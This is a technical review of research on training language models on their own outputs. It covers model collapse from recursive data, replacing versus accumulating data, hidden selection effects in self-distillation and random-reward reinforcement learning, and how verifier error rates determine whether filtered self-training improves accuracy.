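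"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" fine-tuned OPT-125m, a 125-million-parameter language model, on Wikipedia text. The model then predicted the 64 tokens following each 64-token block of the training text, and the next generation was trained on these predictions. Each generation started from a pretrained model. Performance was measured by perplexity on human text, the number of equally likely tokens that would leave the model as uncertain as it is, so lower is better. Without any of the original data, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When a random 10 percent of the original data was mixed in each time, performance fell only slightly. Perplexity was 115 before any fine-tuning, so the later generations kept most of what fine-tuning had taught the first. But their text had become strange, and a ninth-generation continuation of a passage on church architecture listed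 jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Shumailov and colleagues' experiment was an imperfect test of unselected reuse. They generated text with beam search, which tracked five likely continuations and returned the most probable one. This favours likely text, much as a low temperature does. The human-written prompts also brought outside information into every generation.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) removed both complications by sampling at temperature 1 with no human prompt. Perplexity rose from 47 to 102 over ten generations. With 10, 30 or 50 percent fresh human text in each generation, it levelled off at 68, 56 and 52 respectively. Le also tested how much of the damage comes from drift, using simple models that predict each word from the previous two. Trained only on their own samples from *On the Origin of Species* or *Moby-Dick*, these models lost about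 four in five of their rare words in twelve generations. A Wright–Fisher calculation based only on word counts, with nothing fitted to the results, predicted the share of rare words that survived to within 0.03 at every generation.

OPT-125m kept 59 percent of its rare words after ten generations, more than the 33 percent that the drift calculation predicted. Le suggests this happened because each generation started again from the pretrained weights, which still contained the lost words. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that small sequence-generating networks also collapse more slowly than drift predicts, but for a different reason. They assign some probability to items they have never seen, which slows the loss but also preserves spurious items.

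It is less clear whether a loop should restart from the original weights, as STaR does, or continue from the latest ones. In Le's experiments with 30 percent fresh text, the loss on rare words exceeded that of a model trained only on fresh text by 0.83 per word after continuing and by 0.48 after restarting. But when the texts stated unchanging facts about fictional people, continuing worked better because repeated exposure let the models accumulate facts. They answered 65 percent of questions correctly, compared with 19 percent for the models that restarted.

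Le's filtering tests separate the effects of drift and selection. Keeping a random half of the samples, as a coin-toss verifier would, gave the same results as no filter. When the half to which OPT-125m assigned the highest likelihood was kept instead, 5 percent of rare words survived, compared with 57 percent for the random half.

### Replacing or accumulating data

In these experiments, each generation's text replaces most or all of the previous training set. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding the generated text to all the earlier data. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new dataset of the same size, and they trained the next model on either that dataset alone or all the data so far. The table gives the test loss of their smallest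 model (9 million parameters).

| Training data | First model | Fourth model | Tenth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Replaced by a larger generated set each round | 1.82 | 2.18 | Not reported |
| Accumulated, temperature 1 | 1.82 | 1.74 | Not reported |
| Replaced, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Accumulated, temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | Not reported |

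The second row controls for the size of the training set and shows that more generated text alone does not prevent the decline. The slight improvement with accumulation probably reflects longer training, because a single pass through a larger pool involves more steps, so it isn't evidence that the generated stories taught the model anything. The "real" stories also came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, not of human authorship. When data were replaced, lowering the temperature, which selects for likely tokens, did far more damage than drift. Accumulation prevented almost all of that damage.

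Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with linear regression. A model with *d* inputs is fitted to *T* data points with noise variance σ², then generates new labels with fresh noise, and the process repeats. Earlier work had shown that the test error after *n* rounds of replacement is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\,n.$$

For accumulation they prove

$$E_{\text{accumulate}} = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} < \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}.$$

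The data from round *i* make up only 1/*i* of the pool, so their noise adds 1/*i*² to the squared error. These terms never add up to more than about 1.64, however many rounds follow. If each round instead replaces all earlier data with a generated set as large as the accumulated pool would be, the squared error grows like log *n* over *n* rounds.

The question with 30 percent accuracy behaves similarly. The pool starts with ten answers, three of them correct, and each round adds ten of the model's own samples without discarding any. By the same calculation as before, *a*(1 − *a*) is multiplied on average by 1 − 1/(10*i*²) when the pool grows to *i* batches. The product of these factors is about 0.94, so the model keeps giving both correct and incorrect answers, and its accuracy typically settles within about 11 points of 30 percent. Accumulation prevents collapse but doesn't improve expected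 accuracy, which stays at 30 percent.

Accumulation worked less well for images. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error of image generators trained on faces still rose with accumulation, though much more slowly than without it, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

### What researchers still dispute

Much of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions of model collapse across 28 papers, including any increase in error, error that grows without limit, vanishing variance and the loss of rare data. Schaeffer and a co-author had also worked on the accumulation study, so they were not neutral, but their examples are convincing. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained an image generator on accumulating data, its error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They called this collapse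 because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues concluded from the same graph that accumulation had avoided collapse, because the error had stopped rising.

The definitions are easy to confuse in Shumailov and colleagues' Gaussian theorem, which proves that the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit while the variance goes to zero. As Schaeffer and colleagues point out, the distance grows because the mean drifts, not because the variance vanishes. The result also depends on estimating the variance with a divisor of *n* − 1. With a divisor of *n*, the mean's expected squared distance from its starting point never exceeds σ², even though the variance still goes to zero.

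*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that collapse generally persists in mixtures of real and synthetic data unless the synthetic share approaches zero. It compares a mixed dataset with an equally large one made only of real data. A model can do worse than that baseline without getting worse every round, so the result doesn't necessarily contradict the case for accumulation.

Keeping old data while adding new samples does not always prevent collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that this accumulation prevents collapse for maximum-likelihood fitting under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data vanishes, if the number of samples grows slowly with the number of rounds. It also constructs models that learn correctly from real data but collapse arbitrarily fast with accumulation.

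*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) studies bell curves fitted to a growing pool of data. Each new batch mixes real and generated samples, and the curve is fitted without distinguishing between them. If batch *t* has a real share *r*ₜ and makes up a fraction *w*ₜ of the pool when it arrives, the fit converges to the true distribution if and only if the sum of *r*ₜ*w*ₜ over all rounds is infinite. Any fixed positive share of real data satisfies this. With batches of equal size, a share that falls like 1/log *t* is enough, while one that falls like 1/(log *t*)² is not. With no new real data, the fit never converges to the true distribution, but the expected squared error of the estimated mean stays within twice its initial value. Convergence can be very slow when generated samples make up more than half of each batch, so in practice it still helps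 to identify and remove them.

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate how long total collapse would take. In the discrete version of drift, the expected number of rounds is proportional to the number of samples times the entropy of the starting distribution. For a web-sized dataset, they calculate that people could train trillions of models before noticing total collapse, though they expect rare data to disappear sooner. This long delay depends on the enormous sample size. For the question with ten answers per round, the standard approximation from population genetics gives about twelve rounds until the model always gives the same answer. Small steps and shared parameters slow this down in a real network, but a loop that draws a handful of answers per question is still far less protected from collapse than one that uses a web-sized dataset.

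### Which setting resembles real training

Accumulation is the better description of pretraining. Developers keep old datasets and add new text, which includes both human writing and generated text. The new text is partly selected, because people choose what to publish and developers filter what they collect. Using a mathematical model of simple text generators, Riis shows that the outcome depends on the kind of selection. If everything the generators produce is published, the text loses all structure beyond what their short context can reproduce. Selecting for quality or correctness can preserve deeper structure.

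Large-scale evidence is more limited, but it also suggests that the kind of generated text matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined one round of training and found that mixing rephrased text with natural text could help substantially. Generated textbook-style text often made models worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text, and produced patterns typical of model collapse.

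Self-training on a fixed set of questions is closer to replacement, because loops such as STaR generate a new training set each round. They differ from the collapse experiments mainly in their filter, and an accurate filter can raise accuracy by more than drift typically changes it. Suppose we draw samples until ten pass the verifier that accepts 80 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. Refitting to those ten raises expected accuracy from 30 to 53 percent, a gain of 23 points, while refitting to ten unfiltered samples typically moves accuracy by about 14 points in either direction.

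## Finding hidden selection in methods said to have no verifier

Training on a model's own samples leaves its expected accuracy unchanged if every sample counts equally. Yet several papers report large gains from self-training without tests, an answer key or a judge. Differences in which distribution the samples came from and how the loss weighted them explain most of the apparent conflict. One case, training on random rewards, is still partly unexplained.

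### Simple self-distillation

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, had a model write one solution to each of about 10,000 competitive programming problems. They then fine-tuned the model on these solutions without running any of them. The model they studied most closely, Qwen3-30B-Instruct from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, improved its pass@1 from 42.4 to 55.3 percent on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 recent programming problems. On the hard problems, its pass@5 rose from 31.1 to 54.1 percent. It gained 8.5 points on an older set of 374 problems, and five other models gained 2.1 to 7.5 points on the newer set.

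Zhang and colleagues sampled the solutions from a modified version of the model's ordinary distribution. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, they set the temperature to 1.6, kept only the 20 most likely tokens at each position (top-k), and then applied top-p at 0.8.

To test whether better sampling settings would have been enough without training, they ran the original model at a range of temperatures. Its pass@1 stayed between 41.3 and 43.5 percent, and the trained model beat the best of these settings by 11.8 points. They report such margins only for the four Qwen models. For Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, they tested the original model with no top-k limit and the trained one with a limit of 20, so part of those two gains may come from the difference in test settings.

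Zhang and colleagues explain the improvement by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", such as the value after "if n ==", only one token is right, but many wrong ones share a small probability. At a "fork", such as the first line of a function, a loop and a recursive call may both lead to a solution. A low temperature reduces errors at locks but makes the model take the same branch at nearly every fork, while a high temperature produces more variety at forks but more errors at locks. Training on truncated samples removes wrong tokens at the locks, and the high sampling temperature evens out the probabilities of the remaining options at the forks. The trained model can then use a higher temperature safely. In a toy problem with one fork and three locks on each successful path, the best achievable success rate rose from 8.3 to 13.8 percent, and the best temperature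 rose from 0.64 to 2.09.

### The score implied by a sampling setting

This explanation already describes a selection rule, and a short derivation makes it exact. Let *p* be the model's own distribution, *q* the distribution that the training samples come from, and *s* the score function. Fine-tuning on every sample moves the parameters, on average, along

$$\mathbb{E}_q[s] = \sum_y q(y)\,s(y) = \sum_y p(y)\,\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}\,s(y) = \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[\frac{q}{p}\,s\right].$$

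This is the weighted update from the necessity theorem with *V* = *q*/*p*. Changing the sampling settings and then training on every output is therefore equivalent to using a verifier that scores each output *q*/*p*. If *q* equals *p*, every output scores 1 and the expected update is zero.

Temperature makes *q* proportional to *p* raised to the power 1/*T*, so the implied score is proportional to

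$$p(y)^{\,1/T-1}.$$

The exponent is positive below temperature 1, so likely tokens score higher, and negative above it, so unlikely tokens score higher. Truncation gives every removed token a score of zero and every retained token a score of one divided by the retained tokens' combined probability. At temperature 1.6 with truncation, the exponent is −0.375, so the implied verifier gives the tail a score of zero and gives higher scores to the less likely of the remaining tokens.

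The table applies this to the earlier example, in which A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and B is correct.

| Sampling setting | Score for A | Score for B (correct) | Score for C | Covariance with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, no truncation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.32 | 0.79 | 0.53 | −0.063 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.83 | 1.07 | 1.31 | +0.022 |
| Temperature 1, keep the top two | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0 | +0.075 |
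| Temperature 2, keep the top two | 1.13 | 1.45 | 0 | +0.136 |

The last setting, which resembles the recipe of Zhang and colleagues, does best here because the correct answer is plausible but not the one the model is most likely to give. If A were correct, temperature 0.5 would have the highest covariance, at +0.158.

In this case, the covariance between *q*/*p* and correctness equals the altered sampler's accuracy minus the unaltered model's accuracy, because *q*/*p* averages to 1. A few hundred labelled questions are enough to measure both accuracies before training.

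These settings apply to each token separately, so the implied score of a whole text is the product of its token scores, and a single excluded token makes that score zero. If the excluded tail held 1 percent of the probability at each of 1,000 positions, only about one in 23,000 samples drawn without truncation would contain no excluded token. Truncation therefore filters whole programs very strictly, without any test of whether they work.

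The same reasoning raises a doubt about the claim that sampling settings alone can't match the training. A model that fitted *q* perfectly would behave like the original model with the training settings applied first and then the test settings. An engineer could build that two-pass sampler without training the model. The "trained" model in the toy problem is such a sampler, because Zhang and colleagues computed it directly from the original probabilities. They argue that a single pass of temperature, top-k and top-p can't reproduce the effect in general, and their sweep tested single passes. It is an open question how much of the 11.8-point margin a two-pass sampler would recover.

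### Training on gibberish

The implied score ignores correctness, so a model can improve even when its samples are poor. Zhang and colleagues tested this by sampling from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at temperature 2 with no truncation. About 62 percent of the outputs contained no extractable code, and many that began sensibly turned into a jumble of languages partway through. Training on these outputs raised the model's pass@1 by 5.7 points to 48.1 percent.

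That figure is the best of 100 combinations of checkpoint and test temperature, selected by their scores on the benchmark itself. Still, 62 of the 100 beat the original model's 42.4 percent, so the gain wasn't a single lucky run. The gain did depend on truncation at test time. At temperature 2, the implied score is higher for all unlikely tokens, useful or not, so training also makes nonsense more likely. All 100 tests used top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.95, which removed much of that nonsense. At test temperatures of 1.3 and 1.5, this wasn't enough, and the trained model did worse than the original.

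If there is no truncation during sampling and the fit is perfect, the training and test temperatures multiply. The best result used a test temperature of 0.9, so the natural control is the original model at temperature 1.8 with the same top-k and top-p. If that control also reached 48 percent, the training would have added nothing beyond what a change of sampling settings can achieve.

The main recipe contains two other human choices. Zhang and colleagues removed empty responses and single-line stubs, which is a weak explicit verifier. The gibberish experiment kept every output and still produced a gain, so this filter can't be the whole explanation. The researchers also chose the problems, which creates no expected update by itself but determines on which problems the model learns the altered distribution. The effects can spread to other tasks. Llama-3.1-8B's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics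 competition, fell from 4.7 to 0.3 percent after the model was trained on programming problems, because it often wrote a block of code instead of a number. The two 30-billion-parameter models stayed within about two points of their earlier scores on tests outside competitive programming.

In *Self-Verified Distillation*, Lee and Liang (2026) tried a similar recipe on Qwen3-4B, sampling at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95 and training on the samples without a correctness filter. The trained model did worse than the original on both LiveCodeBench v5 and v6. Their temperature was below 1, so their implied score favoured likely tokens, while Zhang and colleagues used temperatures above 1 for every Qwen model. The two studies also differ in checkpoints, problems and training settings, so temperature may not explain the different results. Still, the result shows that raw self-generated code is not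 reliably good training data.

### Colder samples

*A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) instead trains on samples colder than the model's own distribution. Its method, SePT, draws one response per maths question, trains on every response, and uses the updated model to generate the next batch. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sampling temperature rises from 0.6 to 1 over the first two of three passes through the questions. At the start, the implied score is proportional to *p* raised to the power 0.67, so it favours tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. This internal signal is closely related to Grandvalet and Bengio's entropy minimisation.

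Training raised average pass@1 at temperature 1 across six maths benchmarks from 12.5 to 39.5 percent. But the original model reached 22.7 percent when Li and colleagues ran it at temperature 0.3, the best setting for their overall score, so about 10 of the 27 points were available without training. Pass@32 also rose, from 61.0 percent for the original model at temperature 0.3 to 67.9 percent after training, so the method did not simply trade variety for accuracy.

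The other models benefited much less. Li and colleagues tested nine models, and only Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen2.5-7B improved clearly on the average of pass@1, pass@8 and pass@32. The confidence intervals for the change in the other seven included zero, and the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was negative.

One of their controls shows what a cold sampler does on its own. They trained a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on samples that the frozen original produced at temperature 0.3. Tested at temperature 1, this copy scored 50.2 percent pass@1 on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The original model run at temperature 0.3 also scored 50.2 percent. For single attempts, then, the training had just moved the sampler's effect into the parameters, as the formula predicts for a good fit. (Pass@8 was higher after training, at 84.6 against 79.2 percent, so the two were not identical.)

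SePT, which keeps updating the generator, reached 77.2 percent, well above this level. Repeated perfect fitting would only reproduce the original model at lower and lower temperatures, so the extra gain must come from imperfect fitting. Because the network shares its parameters across contexts, training on one context changes its predictions in others. To look for such changes, Li and colleagues compared the two models' next-token predictions after the same 240 partial answers. In seven cases the most likely token had clearly changed, which no temperature setting can produce.

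Some of the improvement also came from finishing more answers. On a panel of 128 questions, the tuned original model gave an extractable answer 81 percent of the time and the trained model 98 percent. Among those answers, 66 percent were correct before training and 77 percent after. If only the share of extractable answers had changed, accuracy would have risen from 54 to about 65 percent, which is roughly half of the observed increase to 75 percent.

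### The control at temperature 1

The closest test of the theorem is to sample at temperature 1 without truncation and train on every sample. Zhang and colleagues derive the same zero expected update for this setting and call it a fixed point. They also included the setting in a grid of shorter runs on Qwen3-30B-Instruct. In the runs without truncation, performance depended mainly on the product of the training and test temperatures, as we would expect if training at temperature 1 changes little. The best run with truncation reached 49.7 percent, higher than any run without truncation.

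Li and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B with sampling and training temperatures both fixed at 1, and average pass@1 rose from 12.5 to 19.3 percent. That is still lower than the untrained model's score at temperature 0.3, but pass@8 also rose from 42.0 to 50.1 percent, and pass@32 from 60.1 to 64.3 percent.

One possible cause is a hidden weighting by length in the loss. The derivation above sums the log-probabilities of a response's tokens, but their code divides this sum by the total number of tokens in the batch. A long response increases that total, so it counts slightly less than a short one. Li and colleagues prove that this makes the expected update nonzero even at equal temperatures. In their simplest example, one answer has one token, the other has two, and the model chooses the short one with probability *p*. The expected update towards the short answer is *p*(1 − *p*)/2. A preference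 for short responses could well help a model that often reaches its length limit before giving its answer.

But the effect is small in a large batch. With 64 responses averaging 1,100 tokens, a response of 3,000 tokens counts only about 3 percent less than one of 700. The effect might add up over many steps, but Li and colleagues do not claim that it explains the gain. Other departures from the theorem include the second optimizer step on each batch, which uses samples from a slightly older model, and the optimizer's rescaling. Li and colleagues also chose SePT's reported checkpoint by its benchmark average. If they did the same for this control, that choice is a form of selection too.

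In another control, the original model generated all the training responses, at a temperature that rose gradually to 1, and only the student learned. The student's pass@1 on MATH-500 was 41.2 percent after 300 rounds but 31.7 percent after 900, close to the original model's 30.4 percent at temperature 1. Apparently, as the training samples became more like the original model's ordinary output, so did the student's responses.

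### Random rewards

Random rewards are the hardest case. Like the coin-toss verifier, they carry no information about the answers, so the expected update is zero. Yet *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning can strengthen mathematical reasoning in some models even when the reward is useless. It reports that GRPO with random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding wrong answers raised the score by 24.1 points, and rewarding only the format of the answer raised it by 13.8.

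These gains did not carry over well to other models or tests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, notes that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores reported in several reinforcement-learning papers with official or standardised evaluations of the same models, and *Spurious Rewards* is first on their list of discrepancies. If the starting score is too low, part of a gain may only come from fixing the test setup.

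Shao and colleagues' own explanation is clipping, which acts as a hidden weight in GRPO. GRPO often takes several steps on the same batch. To limit how far the model moves, clipping drops a push once the token's probability has changed by a set ratio in that direction, typically 20 percent. For a token with probability 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so upward pushes always count. Downward pushes stop counting below 0.72. For a token with probability 0.02, the limits are 0.024 and 0.016, and the model can reach both. Random rewards therefore push likely tokens up slightly more than down. On this account, clipping is an implicit verifier that uses an internal signal, and Qwen2.5-Math benefits because one of its strong habits, reasoning in the form of code, happens to help with maths.

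Several later results suggest that clipping isn't the full explanation. *Checking the Checkers* cites work that found the bias too small to provide a learning signal and observed gains on models outside the Qwen family. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) concludes that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's outputs are. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, although the model almost never reasoned in code. This shows that the code habit isn't essential, though clipping could still work through another habit.

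Contamination, meaning that the model saw the test questions during earlier training, probably explains much of the gain on MATH-500. *Checking the Checkers* cites an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the first 60 percent of each problem and completed 54.6 percent of the problems from memory. Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8 percent. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards produced stable gains. Training that makes a model recall memorised answers more reliably would raise its score even if the reward contributed nothing.

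*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports gains on newly generated arithmetic problems, so contamination can't be the only cause. The paper uses OLMo-2, a model family with public checkpoints from many stages of training. One experiment compared a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining with one from just after the start of "mid-training", a later phase with more task-focused text. Both learned from identical responses with identical random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination. On responses written by the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7. Because the data were the same, the difference must come from what each model could already do.

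A second experiment replaced the questions with random tokens, so there were no correct answers to reward, even by luck. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and finish with a number in a set format, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5 to 68.5 percent on real held-out problems. Without that instruction, every test result stayed between 14.5 and 23 percent. This is strong evidence that the training activates existing habits, possibly including simply answering in the expected format. A prompt alone can have a similar effect. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to the original study, describes a "spurious prompt" that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's result on MATH-500 by 19.4 percent over the default prompt.

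The largest figures in Mao and colleagues' experiments involve another kind of selection, because they come from the best run in each group. One run raised the later checkpoint's score from 13.5 to 80.0 percent, but the average gain in that group was 4.5 points. Random rewards push each run in a different direction, and a researcher who picks the run with the highest test score is using an answer key to select among models. This is legitimate when studying what a model could reach, as Mao and colleagues do, but in a training procedure it would be an external verifier. The average gains are still positive, so choosing the best run does not explain all of the improvement.

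The most likely account combines these causes. A model with strong, useful but underused habits can improve when almost any training makes it use them more consistently, and memorised test questions exaggerate the result. It is less clear why scores rise on average. Clipping, the curvature effects of finite steps and the limited room to fall from a low starting score may all contribute.

GRPO's normalisation can also give lucky guesses extra weight when the verifier is real. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) points out that if only one response in a group of 16 passes, it gets a training weight of √15, or about 3.87, while each passing response in an evenly split group gets a weight of 1. On a very hard question, the only passing response may be a lucky guess.

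### What people choose to publish

The same formula covers a chatbot that trains on the drafts people chose to post. Suppose each user posts whichever of two drafts they prefer. If *W*(*y*) is the average chance that draft *y* beats another draft from the same model, the posted drafts follow the distribution

$$q(y) = 2\,p(y)\,W(y).$$

The implied score *q*/*p* is therefore twice the draft's win rate. With a choice among *K* drafts, it is *K* times the draft's chance of being chosen.

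If the chatbot is right 30 percent of the time and users prefer the correct draft in 70 percent of pairs with only one correct draft, 38.4 percent of the posts are correct. If a confident tone misleads users and they prefer the correct draft in only 40 percent of those pairs, the share falls to 25.8 percent. In both cases, the developer might describe the next round as training on unfiltered web text.

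Ferbach and colleagues (2024) analyse repeated rounds of this process in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*. They treat people's choices as noisy expressions of a reward, and prove that retraining on the chosen outputs raises the expected reward. Without real data, the model eventually produces only the outputs with the highest reward. This loop avoids aimless drift, but it loses variety, and it improves accuracy only to the extent that people choose accurate outputs.

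### How to locate hidden selection

These cases suggest an order in which to examine a procedure that supposedly has no verifier.

1. Write down how the training samples were generated, including temperature, top-k, top-p, length limits and the version of the model. Any difference from the current model at temperature 1 gives each sample an implied score of *q*/*p*.
2. List everything that removes or duplicates samples before training. Filters for empty, malformed, repeated or overlong outputs all count, and so do choices by users.
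3. Read the loss as the code implements it. Check whether it divides by length or by a group's standard deviation, whether it clips updates, and how many steps it takes on each batch.
4. Look for selection after training. Someone may have used the benchmark to choose the checkpoint, the random seed or the test temperature.
5. Remove the suspected weights one at a time. The cleanest control samples at temperature 1 without truncation, keeps everything, sums the loss over tokens and takes one step per batch. If the procedure uses rewards, also shuffle them among the answers to each question. A gain that survives must come from a weight still in place, from an effect of finite steps, or from the test setup.
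6. For each weight that remains, measure whether it favours correct answers. For a sampling setting, compare the accuracy of the altered and unaltered samplers on labelled questions. Then run the original model with the best sampling settings available, because the trained model has to beat that score for the training to be worthwhile.

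## Measuring whether a verifier is good enough

A verifier can reject right answers or accept wrong ones. A few hundred of the model's own answers, marked right or wrong by a trusted source, are enough to estimate both error rates before training. Several theories make predictions from these rates, but their assumptions differ about how the model learns and whether the rates stay fixed.

### Youden's index

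The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Youden's index is the difference, *J* = TPR − FPR. Suppose a model is right 30 percent of the time and an engineer labels 200 of its answers. If the verifier accepts 48 of the 60 right answers and 42 of the 140 wrong ones, the TPR is 0.8, the FPR is 0.3, and *J* is 0.5, with a 95 percent interval of about 0.37 to 0.63. A weak verifier needs a larger sample. If the TPR were 0.55 and the FPR 0.45, the engineer would need about 450 labels to distinguish *J* from zero.

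These intervals assume independent answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight answers to the same question, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, eight answers to one question carry about as much information as two answers to different questions. The sample should therefore cover many questions, with a few answers to each so the engineer can also compare right and wrong answers to the same question.

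Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what *J* implies for training with GRPO. Let *a* be the probability of a right answer and *z* = log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) its logit. The score function for *z* is 1 − *a* when the model samples a right answer and −*a* when it samples a wrong one. If right answers get an average training weight of *A*₊ and wrong ones *A*₋, the expected push on *z* is

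$$a(1-a)A_+ - (1-a)a\,A_- = a(1-a)(A_+ - A_-).$$

The average reward is TPR for a right answer and FPR for a wrong one. GRPO's subtraction of the group average leaves their difference unchanged, so after division by the standard deviation σ the gap *A*₊ − *A*₋ is *J*/σ in a large group. A change in *z* changes *a* by a further factor of *a*(1 − *a*), so

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,a^2(1-a)^2, \qquad \sigma^2 = q(1-q), \qquad q = \mathrm{FPR} + Ja,$$

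where *q* is the overall acceptance rate. Every factor except *J* is positive between 0 and 1. Accuracy therefore rises if *J* is above zero and falls if it is below. At zero, only random drift remains.

To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems, with eight attempts per problem and no penalty for drifting from the original model. They ran each attempt against the problem's tests, then randomly flipped some of the verdicts to produce specific error rates. The table shows accuracy on 594 held-out problems after 1,410 steps, averaged over five runs. Before this training, the model scored 12.8 percent.

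| *J* | True positive rate | False positive rate | Accuracy after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2% | −12.6 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 |

The direction changed at *J* = 0, as predicted, but the decline at *J* = −0.1 was surprisingly steep. This may be because a deteriorating model writes longer answers, and the training software gave zero reward to answers that hit the length limit. That would have rejected more correct answers and lowered *J* further.

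The two verifiers with a *J* of 0.3 produced different gains. The formula partly explains this, because σ is smaller when few answers pass. At 12.8 percent accuracy, the formula predicts an update about 2.3 times as strong for the strict verifier as for the lenient one. With only eight attempts per group, most of the strict verifier's groups contain no passing answer and produce no update, which reduces the predicted advantage to about 1.25. The observed ratio of gains was 1.8.

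Rad and colleagues summarise their theory as "rate, not fate": if *J* is positive, noise slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. They estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the training needed. That fits the early phase, since at 30 percent accuracy a model trained with the 0.8 and 0.3 verifier learns 46 percent as fast as it would with a perfect one. But the slowdown grows later if the verifier rejects right answers, because the remaining error then shrinks like 1/*t* instead of 1/*t*². Cutting a small error rate to a tenth then multiplies the total training time by ten instead of about three.

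The experiment ended too early to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up. A penalty for drifting also changes the prediction, because the model settles where the penalty balances the effect of the verifier's feedback. A smaller *J* then gives a lower final accuracy, however long the training continues. In the experiments in *Checking the Checkers*, which used such a penalty and a fixed amount of training, random errors lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

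### Filtering over several rounds

For a loop that keeps the accepted answers and trains on them, the ratio of the two rates is more useful than their difference. Among all samples, the share of right answers that pass is *a* × TPR and the share of wrong answers that pass is (1 − *a*) × FPR. If the retrained model reproduces the accepted answers exactly, its odds of being right are

$$\frac{a'}{1-a'} = \frac{a}{1-a}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{TPR}}{\mathrm{FPR}}.$$

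If a verifier accepts 80 percent of correct samples and 30 percent of incorrect ones, each round multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.67. A model that starts at 30 percent accuracy has odds of 0.43, which rise to 1.14, 3.05 and 8.13 over three rounds. Its accuracy rises to 53, 75 and 89 percent.

Verifiers with the same *J* can differ greatly here. All four in the next table have a *J* of 0.5, and the model again starts at 30 percent.

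| True positive rate | False positive rate | Odds multiplied by | Samples kept | Accuracy after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 2 | 65% | 46% |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.67 | 45% | 53% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 25% | 72% |
| 0.5 | 0 | No wrong answers remain | 15% | 100% |

A strict filter discards more samples, but an engineer can usually generate more. Verifiers in use differ just as much. According to figures in *Checking the Checkers*, a language model judging answers to MATH-500 accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0 percent of wrong answers and rejected 39.2 percent of right ones. Their *J* values are fairly close, at 0.50 and 0.59, but one round of filtering would raise a model's accuracy from 30 percent to 52 percent with the first and 93 percent with the second. The comparison probably overstates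 the reward model's advantage, because the wrong answers it judged were artificial corruptions.

These projections assume that the rates stay the same, but they often won't. Suppose the verifier is a fixed program that always accepts the same 80 percent of right answers and the same 30 percent of wrong ones. The first round raises accuracy to 53 percent as before. After that, the program accepts every answer the model gives, so both rates are 1, *J* is zero, and further rounds leave accuracy at 53 percent. The model can reach 89 percent only if the verifier makes fresh, random errors each time.

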